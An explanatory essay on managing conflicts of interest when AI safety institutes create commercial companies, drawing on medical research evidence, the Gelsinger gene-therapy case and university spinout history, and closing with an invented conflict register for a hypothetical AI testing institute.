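# Managing conflicts of interest when AI safety institutions create commercial companies

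## What a spinout is and where the conflict lies

A spinout is a company formed to sell something that a university, hospital or nonprofit developed, usually with that institution's staff, data or intellectual property. US universities have formed thousands of them over the past four decades, and organisations that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now form companies too. The originating institution often keeps a tie to the company, such as shares, a licence or directors who sit on both boards. A company with such a tie is a commercial affiliate of the institution, whether or not it began as a spinout.

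The tie causes trouble when the institution has to make impartial judgements. Suppose an institute tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results. Its researchers write a program that detects attempts to misuse a chatbot, and a new company takes over the program, sells it to AI developers and gives the institute a tenth of its shares. A year later, the institute tests a chatbot that relies on the program. If the testers report that the program misses half the attacks, the company loses customers and the institute's shares lose value. If they report that it works, the shares gain value. The testers may be scrupulous and the program excellent, but a reader of a favourable report cannot tell whether the testers were fair or too generous.

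### Individual and institutional conflicts

Medicine has worked on conflicts of interest for longer than AI has, and researchers still use the terms set out in the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). Its chapter on basic concepts, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as sound research or a patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits.

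An individual conflict of interest comes from a person's own interest, such as a tester's shares in the company. An institutional conflict of interest arises when the institution's own interests, or those of its senior officials, risk distorting decisions about its main purpose. The institute's 10% stake in the company creates one even if no tester owns shares. Senior officials count because they act for the institution. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a dean with a large holding in a medical device company, who could assign posts and laboratory space in ways that benefit the company. An institute director who holds shares and also chooses which systems to test is in much the same position.

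Institutional conflicts are in some respects harder to handle than individual ones. A large university can usually find someone without a stake to review a professor's outside interests, but the officers who would review the university's own interests may depend on its financial health for their standing.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. The National Academies chapter therefore treats finding one as a judgement about the situation, not about the professional in it, though people often hear the term as an insult. The chapter also explains why pointing to a good record or inviting others to check the results doesn't resolve the concern. Outsiders can rarely infer motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close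 calls, with plausible reasons on each side. Such calls matter greatly in AI testing, because an evaluator must decide how hard to attack a system before passing it, and readers do not see the attacks that nobody tried.

A researcher who spends three days a week at the company has a conflict of commitment, which concerns time and effort rather than biased judgement. The same researcher can easily have a conflict of interest too.

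Akl, Hakoum and colleagues (2022), in *A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest*, drew on 23 published definitions to build a more detailed scheme. A person with a specific duty has a conflict when a past, present or expected interest poses a significant risk of improperly influencing how they carry it out. Shares are therefore an interest that becomes a conflict when their owner has a duty that bears on the company. To judge whether the risk is significant, Akl and colleagues suggest considering the interest's relevance to the duty, its form, its size and how recent it is.

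They divide interests into seven kinds, by whether the interest belongs to a person or an institution and whether it is financial. Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, applied the scheme to 48 publications. They split financial interests into direct ones, which are measurable gains in money, and indirect ones, which are advantages that can't be directly quantified. The medical examples below draw on both papers, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

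| Kind of interest | Example from medicine | Equivalent at an AI testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, direct financial | Senior academics received fees and shares as directors of US healthcare companies | A tester owns shares in the company whose tool she tests |
| Individual, indirect financial | Research fellows advanced their careers on work that drug companies sponsored | An engineer's professional standing depends on demand for one type of test |
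| Individual, intellectual | A member of a guideline panel judges a question on which he has published a study | A researcher reviews a method after arguing for it in public |
| Individual, personal | An author of a review on infections after ritual circumcision disclosed a religious affiliation | A tester believes on political grounds that AI development should stop |
| Institutional, direct financial | The University of Pennsylvania shared ownership of a company that funded the institute behind a gene-therapy trial | The institute owns a tenth of the company |
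| Institutional, indirect financial | Providers of an autism therapy employed the authors of studies on that therapy | Reports that please developers bring the institute more testing contracts |
| Institutional, non-financial | Universities avoided thorough investigations of their own staff to protect their reputation | The institute campaigns for compulsory testing and also publishes on how well tests work |

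Of the 48 publications that Haarmann and colleagues reviewed, 47 discussed institutions' direct financial interests and only 16 discussed indirect ones. Indirect interests may matter more for an AI evaluator, since an institute that owns no shares can still depend on developers for its next contract. The review also found that an institution's financial and non-financial interests are very hard to separate, because a good reputation tends to bring in money later.

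Rules on intellectual and personal interests need more caution. Akl and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether these interests should count as conflicts, and cite cases in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apparently excluded panellists whose positions did not favour industry. AI safety researchers often hold strong public views about risk, and a rule that treated those views like shareholdings could remove the people best able to criticise a product.

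The two definitions differ on one practical point. Akl and colleagues count an institution's interest only if the individual knows about it, because they are concerned with how it sways that individual. The Institute of Medicine also considers the institution's decisions. If the institute hides its shareholding from its testers, they have no conflict under the Akl definition, but the director who sets their budget and approves publication still knows what the shares are worth. Hiding the shareholding can therefore protect the testers' judgement without removing the institution's conflict.

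### The Bayh-Dole Act and payment in shares

Much of the practical experience with these conflicts comes from US universities and hospitals, partly because of a change in patent law. The textbook chapter *Academic Technology Transfer* says that before 1980, some federal agencies claimed the inventions they funded, some left them to the researchers' institutions, and others had no stated rule. The government held about 30,000 patents and had licensed only about 5 percent of them to industry.

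The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities, other nonprofits and small businesses to own and license inventions they made with federal money. The institution must disclose each invention to the government, decide within two years of the disclosure whether to keep title, and then file for patents. It must also share royalties with the inventors and, after expenses, spend the rest on research or education.

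The royalty rule gives the scientist and the institution a financial interest in the same product. Stanford University, for example, allocates the first 15 percent of net licence revenue to its technology transfer office, which patents and licenses inventions and helps form spinouts. The inventors, their departments and the university then take equal thirds of the rest. Nearly everyone who might question a patented invention therefore gains financially if it succeeds.

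The Bayh-Dole Act does not automatically give institutions ownership of their researchers' inventions. A Stanford researcher had "agree[d] to assign" his future inventions to the university, but he then signed a visitor's form at the company Cetus that assigned them immediately. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's rights, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that federal funding alone did not give the university ownership. The Act covers only federally funded work, so it does not help an AI safety nonprofit funded by private donations. The nonprofit's employment contracts and grant terms determine who owns the software.

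University patenting grew quickly after 1980. ITIF's *The Bayh-Dole Act’s Role in Stimulating University-Led Regional Economic Growth* counts 390 patents awarded to universities in 1980 and 3,088 in 2009, and more than 2,200 new companies in roughly the first two decades after 1980. ITIF, a think tank that strongly favours the Act, credits it for much of this. The timing fits, but biotechnology and computing also grew in those years, and the totals alone don't show how much of the increase was due to the law.

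Universities traditionally licensed their inventions for cash, through fees and royalties. Start-ups have little cash, so universities began to accept shares. In its licensing survey for 1991 to 1995, AUTM, the professional society for technology transfer staff, still described equity as a "relatively new" way to earn money from academic inventions. AUTM's webinar *The True Value of Equity* (2023) explains that the university takes shares in place of a large upfront fee.

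Universities' use of equity deals grew quickly at first. According to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Academic patenting and licensing activities* (2008), US universities signed 99 licences or options involving equity in 1995 and 373 in 2002, but only 278 in 2005. Part of the early rise may reflect more universities answering the survey, but equity deals also grew as a share of all new licences and options, from under 5 percent in 1995 to about 10 percent in 2002. They are far more common among start-ups. *The University as a Venture Investor* reports that universities took equity in 655 (48 percent) of the 1,358 start-ups they initiated in fiscal years 2011 and 2012.

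The number of university spinouts has risen since the 1990s. Universities reported 175 new start-ups in 1994 and 418 in 2005. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) puts the peak at 1,119 in 2020, with 962 in 2024. Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace* gives 1,095 for 2025, though that count may not cover the same institutions. AUTM's *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026) reports a total of more than 19,000 since 1996.

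Taking payment in shares changes a university's conflict of interest as well as its cash flow. A university that has collected a fixed fee gains nothing more from the company's success. Royalties rise with sales, while shares can rise with any good news, including a favourable study, years before there is a product to sell. *Equity and the technology transfer strategies of American research universities* (Feldman, Feller and colleagues, 2002) lists among the advantages of equity that it aligns the interests of universities, industry and faculty. This alignment benefits a university that wants its inventions used, but it is a hazard when the university must also judge the product.

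For *Managing institutional conflicts*, McCoy, Ward and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 senior officials who handle research integrity and conflicts of interest at leading US research institutions. The officials described a basic tension between their own work and that of the technology transfer office, and one called it an "inherent conflict" within a nonprofit. Many still had good working relations with that office, and one saw a "creative tension" that served the institution's mission.

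### Four routes to a commercial affiliate

A safety institution can end up with a commercial affiliate by licensing something to a new company, converting itself into a company, creating a company it controls, or losing staff who leave to start one. The conflict of interest lies in a different place in each case.

Licensing is the model universities use. The institution stays a nonprofit and grants a company the right to use its software, data or patents in return for cash, shares or both. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, did this with Paige.AI, a company that uses its pathology slides. The licence gives the institution, and often the inventors, a direct financial interest. It also creates a conflict over price when the researchers who founded the company advise the institution on what the licence is worth. But the company does the selling, so the institution's testers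 don't also have to win customers. The institution can also end its financial conflict comparatively easily, by taking a fixed fee at the start or selling its shares later.

Conversion turns the organisation itself into a business, as happened with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The new business is often a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. PBC status gives directors legal room to turn down profitable work that would harm the purpose. The profit motive remains, however, and under Delaware law, which governs many US companies, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the two. Because one organisation now employs everyone, staff no longer have loyalties divided between a nonprofit and a separate company. But the organisation doing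 the evaluations now has shareholders, and its customers may include the developers it evaluates. The leaders who decide to convert also have a conflict of interest if they will receive shares.

Some young organisations have no charity of their own to convert and work instead under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that legally houses the project. In the fullest form of the arrangement, the sponsor receives the donations, employs the staff and signs the contracts, usually for a percentage of the project's income. Under that form, the sponsor generally owns what the project has built, and a new company must obtain those assets from it. This puts someone other than the founders on the selling side. How much this protects against a conflict of interest depends on whether the sponsor understands the assets well enough to bargain over them. The sponsor may also be reluctant to quarrel with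 a project that pays it fees.

An institution can keep a say over its company by controlling it, through a majority of votes or the power to appoint directors. OpenAI's nonprofit is the best-known example in AI. Because the nonprofit can replace the directors, the company is less likely than a licensee to drop the safety purpose once it has the technology. But control also creates the most serious institutional conflict of the four routes. The company may become the nonprofit's largest asset and main source of income, so delaying a risky product would cost the nonprofit money too. Leaders may serve on both boards. Contracts between the two are related-party transactions, which are deals between an institution and its own insiders or a company those insiders own or run. The prices in these contracts are not tested in an ordinary market.

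When staff leave to found a company, as former OpenAI employees did when they started Anthropic in 2021, the institution may have no shares, licence or control. That avoids a direct financial conflict for the institution, and a clean departure ends the founders' double role. The difficulty arises mostly in the months before they leave. The definition from Akl and colleagues includes expected interests, and they cite a study of 55 FDA medical reviewers in blood and cancer medicine. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for biopharmaceutical companies. The figures do not show that any reviewer was lenient towards a future employer, but reviewers had the prospect of such a job while they reviewed. A safety researcher who plans a company has a similar reason to steer projects towards it, or to withhold a result that would help a competitor. After the departure, colleagues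 who hope to join the new company may end up testing its product. If the employment contracts were vague, the institution may find, as Stanford did, that it cannot show it owns what the founders took with them.

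## What university and hospital evidence shows about financial stakes and research

An institution needs some idea of how often conflicts of interest distort research before it decides how much effort to spend managing them. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. For *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003) screened 1,664 references from 1980 to October 2002 and found 37 studies with original quantitative data on financial ties between companies, scientists and academic institutions.

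About a quarter of investigators had industry affiliations, and roughly two thirds of academic institutions owned shares in start-ups that paid for research at the same institution. Such an institution receives research money from the company, and its shares may also rise in value if the research goes well. The two-thirds figure is more than 20 years old, however, and does not measure the size of the holdings, so a university with one small holding counts as much as a university with fifty.

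### Company funding and favourable results

Eight of the articles that Bekelman and his co-authors found compared company-sponsored research with other research, covering 1,140 original studies. Sponsored studies were more likely to reach conclusions that suited industry (pooled odds ratio 3.60, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half of independent studies favour a product, the odds are 1 to 1. The odds for sponsored studies would then be 3.6 to 1, meaning that 78 percent of them would favour it.

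Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has since examined a larger set of papers on drugs and medical devices. Its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, includes 75 papers. It reports risk ratios, which compare percentages directly, so a ratio of 1.34 means that an outcome was 34 percent more common in sponsored studies than in others. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

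| Outcome in company-sponsored studies, compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |
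| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

The two reviews may agree quite closely, even though these ratios are much smaller than 3.60. If two thirds of independent studies favour a product, the odds are 2 to 1. An odds ratio of 3.6 raises them to 7.2 to 1, or 88 percent, which is only about 1.3 times two thirds. Cochrane rated the quality of its evidence as moderate on effectiveness, low on conclusions and very low on harms. Four papers are too few to tell whether sponsors' studies understate harms, which is what an AI safety institute would most like to know.

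The usual checks on a trial's quality do not explain the difference. Sponsored and independent studies did equally well on assigning patients to treatments, following them up and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). A careful reader using a standard checklist would therefore have found little wrong with the sponsored studies.

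Industry-sponsored trials may favour the sponsor partly because of what the sponsor chooses to test. In *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, Bekelman says that companies tend to sponsor trial designs that favour pro-industry results, which four of the studies in his review had examined. For example, a company might run a trial impeccably but compare its drug with a weak alternative. Companies may also sponsor trials of the products they think most likely to work, in which case some of the favourable results reflect good products rather than biased research.

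The quality of sponsored products cannot easily explain the last row of the table. Even when a drug works well, a study's conclusions should match its data, and in sponsored studies they did so less often than in other studies. This finding rests on only six papers, but every kind of testing involves drawing conclusions from results. An AI evaluator also has to summarize its results in a few sentences about whether a system is safe enough, and many readers will see only those sentences.

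All of these figures are averages. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who has written on conflicts of interest, says in the same article that the funding effect appears "on a population scale". The effect is a reason to be more cautious about sponsored research in general, but it cannot show that a particular sponsored study is wrong.

### The Gelsinger case

A death at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 1999 made financial stakes in research a national issue. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes it as one of the defining cases in the recent history of research on humans. The case involved shares held by a scientist and a university, and a company that funded the laboratory.

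Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder that keeps the liver from processing ammonia properly. Diet and drugs generally kept it under control. James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, hoped to treat the disorder by using a disabled adenovirus to carry a working copy of the OTC gene into the liver.

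Wilson had helped found a company, Genovo, in 1992, the year before Penn recruited him. Genovo had the right to market his gene-transfer discoveries, and by 1999 it was giving the institute more than $4 million a year, a substantial part of the institute's budget. Wilson and his immediate family held 30 percent of the company in nonvoting shares. Penn held 3.2 percent, and some current and former employees of the university and the institute also held shares.

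Penn knew about the conflict well before the trial began. In December 1994 its technology transfer office asked the medical centre's conflict of interest committee to review Wilson's involvement with Genovo. Members worried that his several roles would affect how the medical school allocated resources and applied its policies. Draft minutes of a February 1995 meeting also include a question about how Wilson and Penn could "avoid liability for damages if a patient died", which does not appear in the final minutes.

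*The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (Robin Fretwell Wilson, 2010) used internal documents from the family's lawsuit to reconstruct how a Penn committee let James Wilson keep his stake in Genovo. The committee recommended that his shares carry no votes and that he be barred from the company's scientific advisory board. Penn also made him give up the inventor's share of equity and royalties that he would otherwise have received. But the documents implied that the stake he kept was worth $28.5 million to $33 million.

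These conditions did much less to limit his part in the research. Penn said that Wilson did not recruit patients, obtain their consent or treat them, and a surgeon, Steven Raper, was the principal investigator. But Wilson was a co-investigator and the trial's sponsor, the person formally responsible for it to the FDA. He was extensively involved in the animal studies, the design of the trial, changes to its protocol and the analysis of its results.

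The trial started in 1997 and aimed to find a safe dose, so the researchers did not expect participants to benefit. They gave the virus to 18 people in six groups, each at a higher dose than the last. Gelsinger was the eighteenth participant and the second to receive the highest dose. He had the infusion on 13 September 1999 and died four days later, after a massive immune reaction and multiple organ failure. The other person on that dose had a fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary changes in laboratory tests. In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009), James Wilson wrote that it was still unclear why Gelsinger's reaction was so much worse.

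Investigators then found serious faults in the way the team had run the trial:

- Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough on the day of the infusion to meet the trial's own entry requirement.
- Earlier participants had shown liver toxicity severe enough that the protocol required a halt, but the researchers did not tell the FDA immediately and the trial went on.
- The researchers did not promptly give the FDA the results of animal tests that suggested a significant risk.
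- They changed the protocol several times without telling the FDA, and failed to make some changes that they had agreed to.
- The consent form that Gelsinger received did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The version that Penn's review board approved in 1995 had included this.

The form did include a statement that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Such statements were highly unusual at the time, but this one was a single sentence and gave no amounts.

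The FDA closed all the institute's clinical trials in January 2000. That August, Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo for stock. Wilson's share of the stock was then worth about $13.5 million and Penn's about $1.4 million, but the price later fell sharply, so both may have received much less. Gelsinger's family sued in September and settled in November for an undisclosed sum.

The federal government reached its own civil settlements in February 2005. Penn paid $517,496 and the Children's National Medical Center, where another investigator worked, paid $514,622, according to *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's reprint of the Justice Department's announcement. The government alleged that the researchers and their institutions had made false statements to funders, regulators and review boards, and had failed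 to obtain proper consent. Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years. Nobody admitted the allegations, though Wilson wrote in 2009 that some of them "indeed had merit" and accepted full responsibility for the problems.

### Whether money caused the death

Blaming the death on money requires showing that the financial interest led to the lapses and that the lapses led to the death. There is a good case that the lapses led to the death. If the team had followed its entry requirement, Gelsinger would not have received the infusion that day, and if it had stopped when earlier patients fell ill, he might never have received it.

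The link between the money and the lapses is much weaker. Steinbrook found no evidence that the financial interests had any relation to the death, and Wilson denied that possible gains had influenced any clinical decision. Ambition, eagerness to help patients, or poor oversight could have produced the same mistakes. Penn had more than 3,900 research projects involving people at the time, and Wilson recalled that its review boards had a staff of five.

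Researchers elsewhere were also failing to report problems. After Gelsinger's death, federal agencies reminded gene-transfer teams of their duty to report serious adverse events, and the National Institutes of Health soon received nearly 700 reports, including some about deaths that had occurred before his. Late reporting was therefore not limited to the laboratory whose director owned 30 percent of the sponsor, though the comparison is rough because the other researchers may have had financial interests of their own.

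No court examined the matter either, because the case settled before trial. The family's complaint alleged that Penn and several doctors had substantial financial interests in the research. *Legal liabilities in research* points out that a trial would have had to consider when an undisclosed conflict makes someone liable, and whether people in authority who know of a conflict must step in.

Robin Fretwell Wilson doubts that anyone could prove the connection without a confession from the researcher. For the same reason, an innocent researcher can't clear his name. Penn and James Wilson had no effective answer to the charge that they had pursued the research for profit, even if it was false. They could have avoided this by giving up their shares or letting another institution run the trial.

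Selling James Wilson's shares would have greatly reduced his own conflict, but Penn would still have had an interest in the virus. The sale also would not have directly addressed the problem with the consent form. The review board approved a form that disclosed the monkey deaths and trusted the researchers to use it. Robin Fretwell Wilson argues that compulsory monitoring after approval would presumably have caught the change to the form. Penn's plan restricted James Wilson's role in the company, but most of the faults investigators later found were in the trial.

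Penn's shares may not have been its most important interest. At the sale price, they were worth about a third of what Genovo gave the institute in a single year. An AI safety institute that sold its shares in a spinout but still relied on the company for its budget would still have most of a conflict like Penn's.

### Research on institutions' own interests

The evidence on institutional conflicts consists largely of individual cases such as Gelsinger's. Haarmann and colleagues reviewed 48 publications on research at healthcare providers and classed 32 as empirical, but few of these did more than present cases. The 48 publications appeared between 1998 and 2022, and 42 focused on North America. Nearly all discussed gifts, endowments or grants. Half discussed income from intellectual property or shares, and only a handful dealt with the commercialisation of research.

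Of the 48 publications, 45 named bias in the research process as a possible consequence of institutional conflicts. The reviewers did not separate demonstrated consequences from those that authors merely discussed, and they did not assess the quality of the publications. The count therefore shows that people in the field worry about such bias, but gives little indication of how often it occurs.

Cases also come to light because something went wrong. A university that owned shares, published a damaging result and lost money is unlikely to become a case study, so a collection of cases cannot show how common either outcome is. Haarmann and colleagues describe the case of Nancy Olivieri, who led a drug trial connected with the University of Toronto and tried to warn of major safety risks. By their account, the university removed her from her position while one of its directors was helping the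 drug's maker, Apotex, to lobby against new patent rules. Apotex had been supporting the university's planned medical centre, and the case shows that an institution can have a strong reason to protect a company even if it owns no shares in it.

Non-financial interests, such as reputation and career advancement, appeared in 25 of the 48 publications. Haarmann and colleagues still consider them under-researched, partly because many publications gave too little detail to tell whether an interest belonged to a person or an institution.

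They do cite two studies that come closer to measuring the effect of working for an interested organisation. One found that authors directly involved in breast-cancer screening were less likely than others to acknowledge that screening leads to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. The other found that, in research on early interventions for autistic children, few authors whose employers provided the intervention disclosed this as a conflict. Neither study shows why the authors wrote as they did, since people who believe in screening may choose to work in it. But both concern people whose employer depends on an activity rather than on shares.

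### Patents, publication and secrecy

Some of the evidence is more favourable to commercial work. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (2009), by Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, found that academic life scientists who patented published more papers, and that the quality of their papers did not fall. These findings run against the common fear that scientists who patent their discoveries will neglect open research. The study used the career records of 3,862 scientists. Productive scientists are more likely to patent in the first place, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefits of patenting. To correct for this, Azoulay, Ding and Stuart estimated from each scientist's earlier record how likely that person was to patent, and weighted the data accordingly.

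However, the study found signs that patenting scientists moved towards questions of commercial interest. This may not matter much at a university with thousands of researchers, because others can take up the neglected questions. But a safety institute with 20 researchers could drop the work that no customer would pay for, even while publishing more papers than ever.

Company money can also support research that would otherwise struggle to find funds. Wilson wrote that established drug companies were hard to interest in gene therapy for OTC deficiency in the early 1990s, because the field was new and the market small. Genovo and the National Institutes of Health became the main funders of the trial and his laboratory. Some experts cited by Steinbrook consider a general presumption against financial conflicts too harsh because it would hold back vital research.

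Scientists with commercial ties may publish many papers and still delay or withhold particular results. Bekelman and colleagues found that industry sponsorship was associated with restrictions on publication and data sharing. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,167 scientists at leading US research universities. About a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and about 9 percent had refused to share results with other university scientists. Delays were more common among those who worked with industry or were commercialising their research. The most common reason was to allow time for a patent application, but over a quarter of those who had delayed said they wanted to slow the spread of undesired results.

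Scientists also have other reasons for withholding data. *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (Campbell and colleagues, 2002) found that 47 percent of surveyed geneticists who had asked other academics for material related to published work reported at least one refusal in the previous three years. People who refused most often cited the effort of producing the material.

An AI safety researcher may have good grounds to withhold a method for defeating a model's safeguards, since publishing it could help attackers. A company that sells protection against that method also has a commercial reason to withhold it. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell these reasons apart, so the medical figures on secrecy are a poor guide to how much secrecy in AI safety is improper.

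### How far the evidence applies to AI safety research

The main weakness of this evidence is that its best numbers, Bekelman's odds ratio and Cochrane's risk ratios, compare sponsored studies with unsponsored ones. Bekelman and his co-authors also counted how many universities held shares in companies that sponsored their research, but neither review reports whether a university that owns part of a company produces more favourable research about its products than one that does not.

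The sponsorship figures may overstate the effect of ownership. A sponsor may choose the question, design the study and control the data, whereas a university with 3 percent of a company's shares may do none of these things, and its scientists may not know about the holding. But the figures may also understate the effect, because a research grant usually pays the same whatever the result, while shares gain value from good news. The institution also sets its researchers' budgets and decides whom to promote, which a sponsor cannot do directly. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

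Robin Fretwell Wilson cites survey findings that potential research participants regard equity as much more troubling than payments for each patient or other financial conflicts. These findings are about trust and don't show whether equity biases research more, but an institute that depends on its reputation for independence has to care about trust as well.

Drug trials are a fairly close comparison for an institute that AI developers pay to test their models. The developer can influence which dangers the institute looks for, how long it has for testing and which version of the model it sees, and the institute then chooses the wording of its conclusions. It is reasonable to expect a bias in the developer's favour on average, but its size is unknown. AI testing largely lacks the established rules on registration and analysis that drug trials follow, so an AI evaluator has more room to make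 choices that favour the developer. On the other hand, a second team can repeat many AI tests in days, while repeating a drug trial takes years. Whether this protects against bias depends on who gets access to the model.

Medicine's strictest rules apply less easily to AI safety institutions, because they rest partly on the duty to patients. After Gelsinger's death, an outside panel told Penn that equity in clinical trials might be unwise "even if, in reality, there is no practical effect whatsoever". The panel contrasted investments in new therapies with ventures such as computer technology, which involve no responsibility for patient care. An AI safety institute that owns part of an ordinary software company can fairly rely on that distinction. It can rely on it less when it tests the company's product and other people use the report to decide whether the product is safe to release, because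 those people depend on the institute's judgement much as patients depend on a doctor's. This is an ethical argument, and no study has tested it.

In any field, a bias large enough to matter can be too small to detect in one institute's record. Suppose an institute publishes 20 reports, half of which would favour the developer if the testers were impartial. A bias as large as the one Cochrane found for conclusions would raise the expected number of favourable reports from 10 to about 13. An impartial institute would produce 13 or more by chance about one time in eight. An outsider could not tell from those 20 reports whether the institute was biased, even if they knew that the correct figure was half, and in practice nobody knows the correct figure.

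## Listing the conflicts before the company is formed

An institution should list the interests that might bias it before anyone signs a licence or share agreement, because no one can tell from a few dozen reports whether it is biased. It can list them in a conflict register, a table with one row for each interest. The columns record who holds the interest, what it is worth, which decisions it could affect, who else could make those decisions, and what event should prompt a review of the entry.

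Conflicts are easier to address before signing, when the institution can still choose another negotiator, move a researcher off a test or drop the deal. One administrator told McCoy and colleagues about learning of conflicts only after the institution had booked a clinical trial and assigned its investigator. Changing the investigator's role at that point was cumbersome and delayed the research.

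### An invented example

The institute described here is invented. It tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and has 40 staff, seven trustees and a budget of $8 million a year. AI developers pay $2 million of that for tests, and donors give the rest. The staff have built a tool that monitors models in use and raises an alert when one seems to be doing something dangerous.

The institute plans to form a company to sell the tool. Two senior researchers will found it, one of whom designed the tool while the other runs the institute's model tests. One trustee wants to invest. The likely customers include developers whose models the institute tests. Before negotiations start, the register might look like this:

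| Who holds the interest | What it is worth | Decisions it touches | Who else could decide | What reopens the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who designed the tool | Founder's shares and a salary, not yet agreed | The price of the tool; which code, data and staff the company gets | A trustee with no stake, advised by an outside licensing specialist | A written offer of shares or a job; a new round of investment |
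| Researcher who runs the model tests | Founder's shares and a salary, not yet agreed | Which models to test, for how long, and how to word the results | A senior tester who will not join the company and whose pay the founder does not set | The company starts talks with a developer whose model is due for testing |
| Trustee who wants to invest | The sum she plans to invest, which she must state | Whether to form the company, and on what terms | The other six trustees | She invests, sells or changes the sum |
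| The institute, as part-owner | Shares and licence fees, not yet agreed | Whether to publish faults in the tool; which research to fund | Trustees with no stake, advised by an outside researcher | The company issues shares; the institute's yearly income from it passes $400,000 |
| The institute, as a paid tester | $2 million a year, a quarter of the budget | Test results for developers that may buy the tool | An outside evaluator who repeats some of the tests | A developer signs or ends a contract with the institute or the company |
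| The director | No cash value, but she has told donors that the company will succeed | Whether to delay or abandon the company | The chair of the trustees | Someone reports a serious fault in the tool |
| Testers who have worked with the founders | Friendship, and perhaps a future job | Reviews of the tool and of competing tools | A reviewer who has never worked with the founders | A tester applies to join the company |

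### Filling in the columns

The first column needs to cover the institution as well as its people. In 2011 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported on institutions with grants from the National Institutes of Health. According to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011), some of their policies covered only the institution's financial interests, some only those of its officials and employees, and others both. A policy limited to officials would miss the invented institute's $2 million of testing income, which may influence its reports more than either founder's shares.

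Large universities find this column hard to complete. Susan Ehringhaus, then a lawyer at the Association of American Medical Colleges, told Inside Higher Ed that a university must gather all its investments, gifts and company holdings, add the interests of its officials, and match everything against all the research on campus. An institute with 40 staff and one planned company could do this in a few days.

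The second column should give amounts wherever possible, because without them a reviewer cannot tell a trivial holding from a large one. An earlier Inspector General report, from 2009, found that nearly half of NIH grantees did not ask researchers for the specific value of their shares or payments. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Report focuses on researchers’ conflicts of interest* adds that 90 percent of grantees left it entirely to researchers to decide which interests they had to report, and that grantees did not routinely verify the answers.

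The invented institute can avoid these faults by asking staff and trustees to list in a register every interest they have in the company, its customers and its competitors. The person who keeps the register then decides which interests matter and checks the entries against draft contracts and job offers. Nobody knows what the founders' shares are worth before the company exists, but the register can include the percentage on offer and a rough range of values.

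The third column works best when it lists specific decisions that someone could hand over to someone else. "Research" is too broad, but "how long to test this developer's model" is specific enough. The entry doesn't need to include a prediction of whether the interest will make the institute more lenient or harsher. The institute might be lenient with a developer that is about to buy the tool, but it could also gain from a harsh report, because a developer whose model fails a test has a new reason to buy monitoring software.

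Naming another decision-maker goes further than disclosure, which warns readers about a conflict but leaves the same person in charge. Disclosure was the most common response among the NIH grantees that identified institutional conflicts. The substitute must also be free of the interest, which is easier to check when all the interests are in one table. For example, the director has told donors that the company will succeed, so the institute names a trustee in the register to negotiate with the founders in her place. If nobody inside the institute can make a decision impartially, the institute has to find someone outside or change the deal.

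The last column lists events because a yearly review can come too late. If the company starts talks with a developer in March and the institute tests that developer's model in April, a review in December won't help. The $400,000 threshold is 5 percent of the institute's budget. The exact figure is arbitrary, but the trustees can set it more impartially before the institute relies on the money.

### Reputation, careers and loyalty

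Three of the interests in the example are at least partly non-financial: the director's reputation, the testers' friendship with the founders, and the testers' career hopes. Such interests are easy to leave off the list because they have no price, but they can affect decisions even when nobody owns shares.

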